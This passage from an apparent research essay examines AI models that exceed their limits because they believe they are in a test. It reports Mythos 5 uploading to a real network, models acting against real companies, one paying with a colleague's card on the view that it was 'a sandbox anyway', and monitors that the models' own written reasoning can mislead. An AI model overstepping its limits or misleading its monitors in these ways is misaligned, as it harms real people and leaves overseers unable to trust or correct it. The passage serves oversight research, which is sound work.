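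These reruns don't show how far the belief caused the conduct. The flat statement worked, so belief mattered to some extent, but the conduct may also have shaped the belief. When researchers paused the session soon after Mythos 5 settled on the upload and asked, the model acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of answers. About 180 actions later, the figure was near 15%, although the model had by then seen more evidence of a real network. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the decision, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model carried on partly because it had already started.

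In another incident, an unreleased research model ran checks, wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. It backed off in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it acted against the target from about 69% to 23%. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also assumed its targets were part of the exercise. It had tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work.

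Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it relied heavily on other models to grade the results. It has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, and METR is conducting an independent investigation. Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Why "this is only a test" can make conduct worse

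Breaking into a machine during a hacking exercise harms nobody, and the people who set the task want the model to succeed. A model that believes it is in an exercise can therefore treat an action it would otherwise refuse as harmless or even required. This fits what Hsu and Arnesen found about the purpose of a test. A model has a reason to be careful if it thinks the test is about its conduct, but caution looks like failure if it thinks its hacking skill is being tested.

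Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by exceeding the limits set for it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every such run, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors.

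The percentages are hard to interpret because these models were right that the situation was simulated. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic would need to measure the same rates in a setting that the models believed was real. As it gets better at building such a setting, it has to rely more on trust that nothing outside can be harmed.

The habit may come from training. Companies train models on huge numbers of practice tasks, many of them in simulated software, where "this isn't real" is usually correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour towards a mock website or application by saying the site or application was simulated. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in "a sandbox anyway". Anthropic did not find that training consistently rewarded this. On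 certain computer-use tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late, which was still higher than in most other recent models.

A model that is usually right in training when it labels a conversation a test can be nearly always wrong after training, because tests are then rare. Suppose a model labels 80% of tests as tests and mislabels 20% of real conversations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, close to Opus 4.6's score. If 10 of 10,000 conversations are tests, it will correctly label eight of them as tests and mislabel 1,998 real ones. If it relaxed its standards whenever it labelled a conversation a test, it would almost always do so with real people.

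This is a problem for Ivanov's argument that it is acceptable for models to suspect a test during both tests and real use, if they can't tell the two apart. Test results would then be more informative, since the model would behave the same way in both. But if suspicion makes a model reckless, it will be reckless with real users too. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude, which cheema quotes, says it is prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". A model that followed this advice would be safer whether it mistook a test for real use or real use for a test.

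Anthropic also has some evidence that training can help. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and trained it further with more exercises that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The median score on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, fell from 6 to 2. The released Mythos 5 had a median of 4. Anthropic had left such exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake.

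### A detector that nobody designed

A website's bot detection and a model's evaluation awareness rely on similar cues and make similar mistakes. Both can change what an auditor sees without any error message. But a website's owner or supplier chose the detection rules, and someone can read them or turn them off, whereas Mythos 5 treated PyPI as simulated without anyone at Anthropic writing a rule for it to do so.

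A model can also learn to recognise tests from training that has another aim. Li and colleagues cite *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) for the finding that reasoning about tests and grading emerged in OpenAI's o3 from training on capabilities alone. An auditor therefore can't treat a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use as proof that the company meant to deceive anyone, whereas Portland could treat Uber's tags on officials' accounts as proof.

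The detector is now part of the model being audited. Asking the model whether it is being tested raises that possibility and may change its answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. Researchers can read the model's reasoning instead of asking, but the reasoning can mislead them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's written reasoning, and about half when given only the actions.

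Researchers with enough access to an AI model have an advantage over people who audit platforms. They can return to one moment in a session, change a single line, and rerun the session from there hundreds of times, which nobody can do with TikTok's feed. Anthropic studied the Mythos 5 incident mainly by reading the model's actions and written reasoning, and used such reruns to test what had caused its behaviour.

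*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing descriptions of particular tests and monitoring methods from models' training text. This resembles an auditor keeping the questions secret, and it might have prevented a case like BrowseComp, where the model identified the benchmark by name. Cam says the argument rests largely on intuition and still needs experiments. Filtering would do less about a habit learned in simulated practice tasks, because the model learns it from the tasks themselves.
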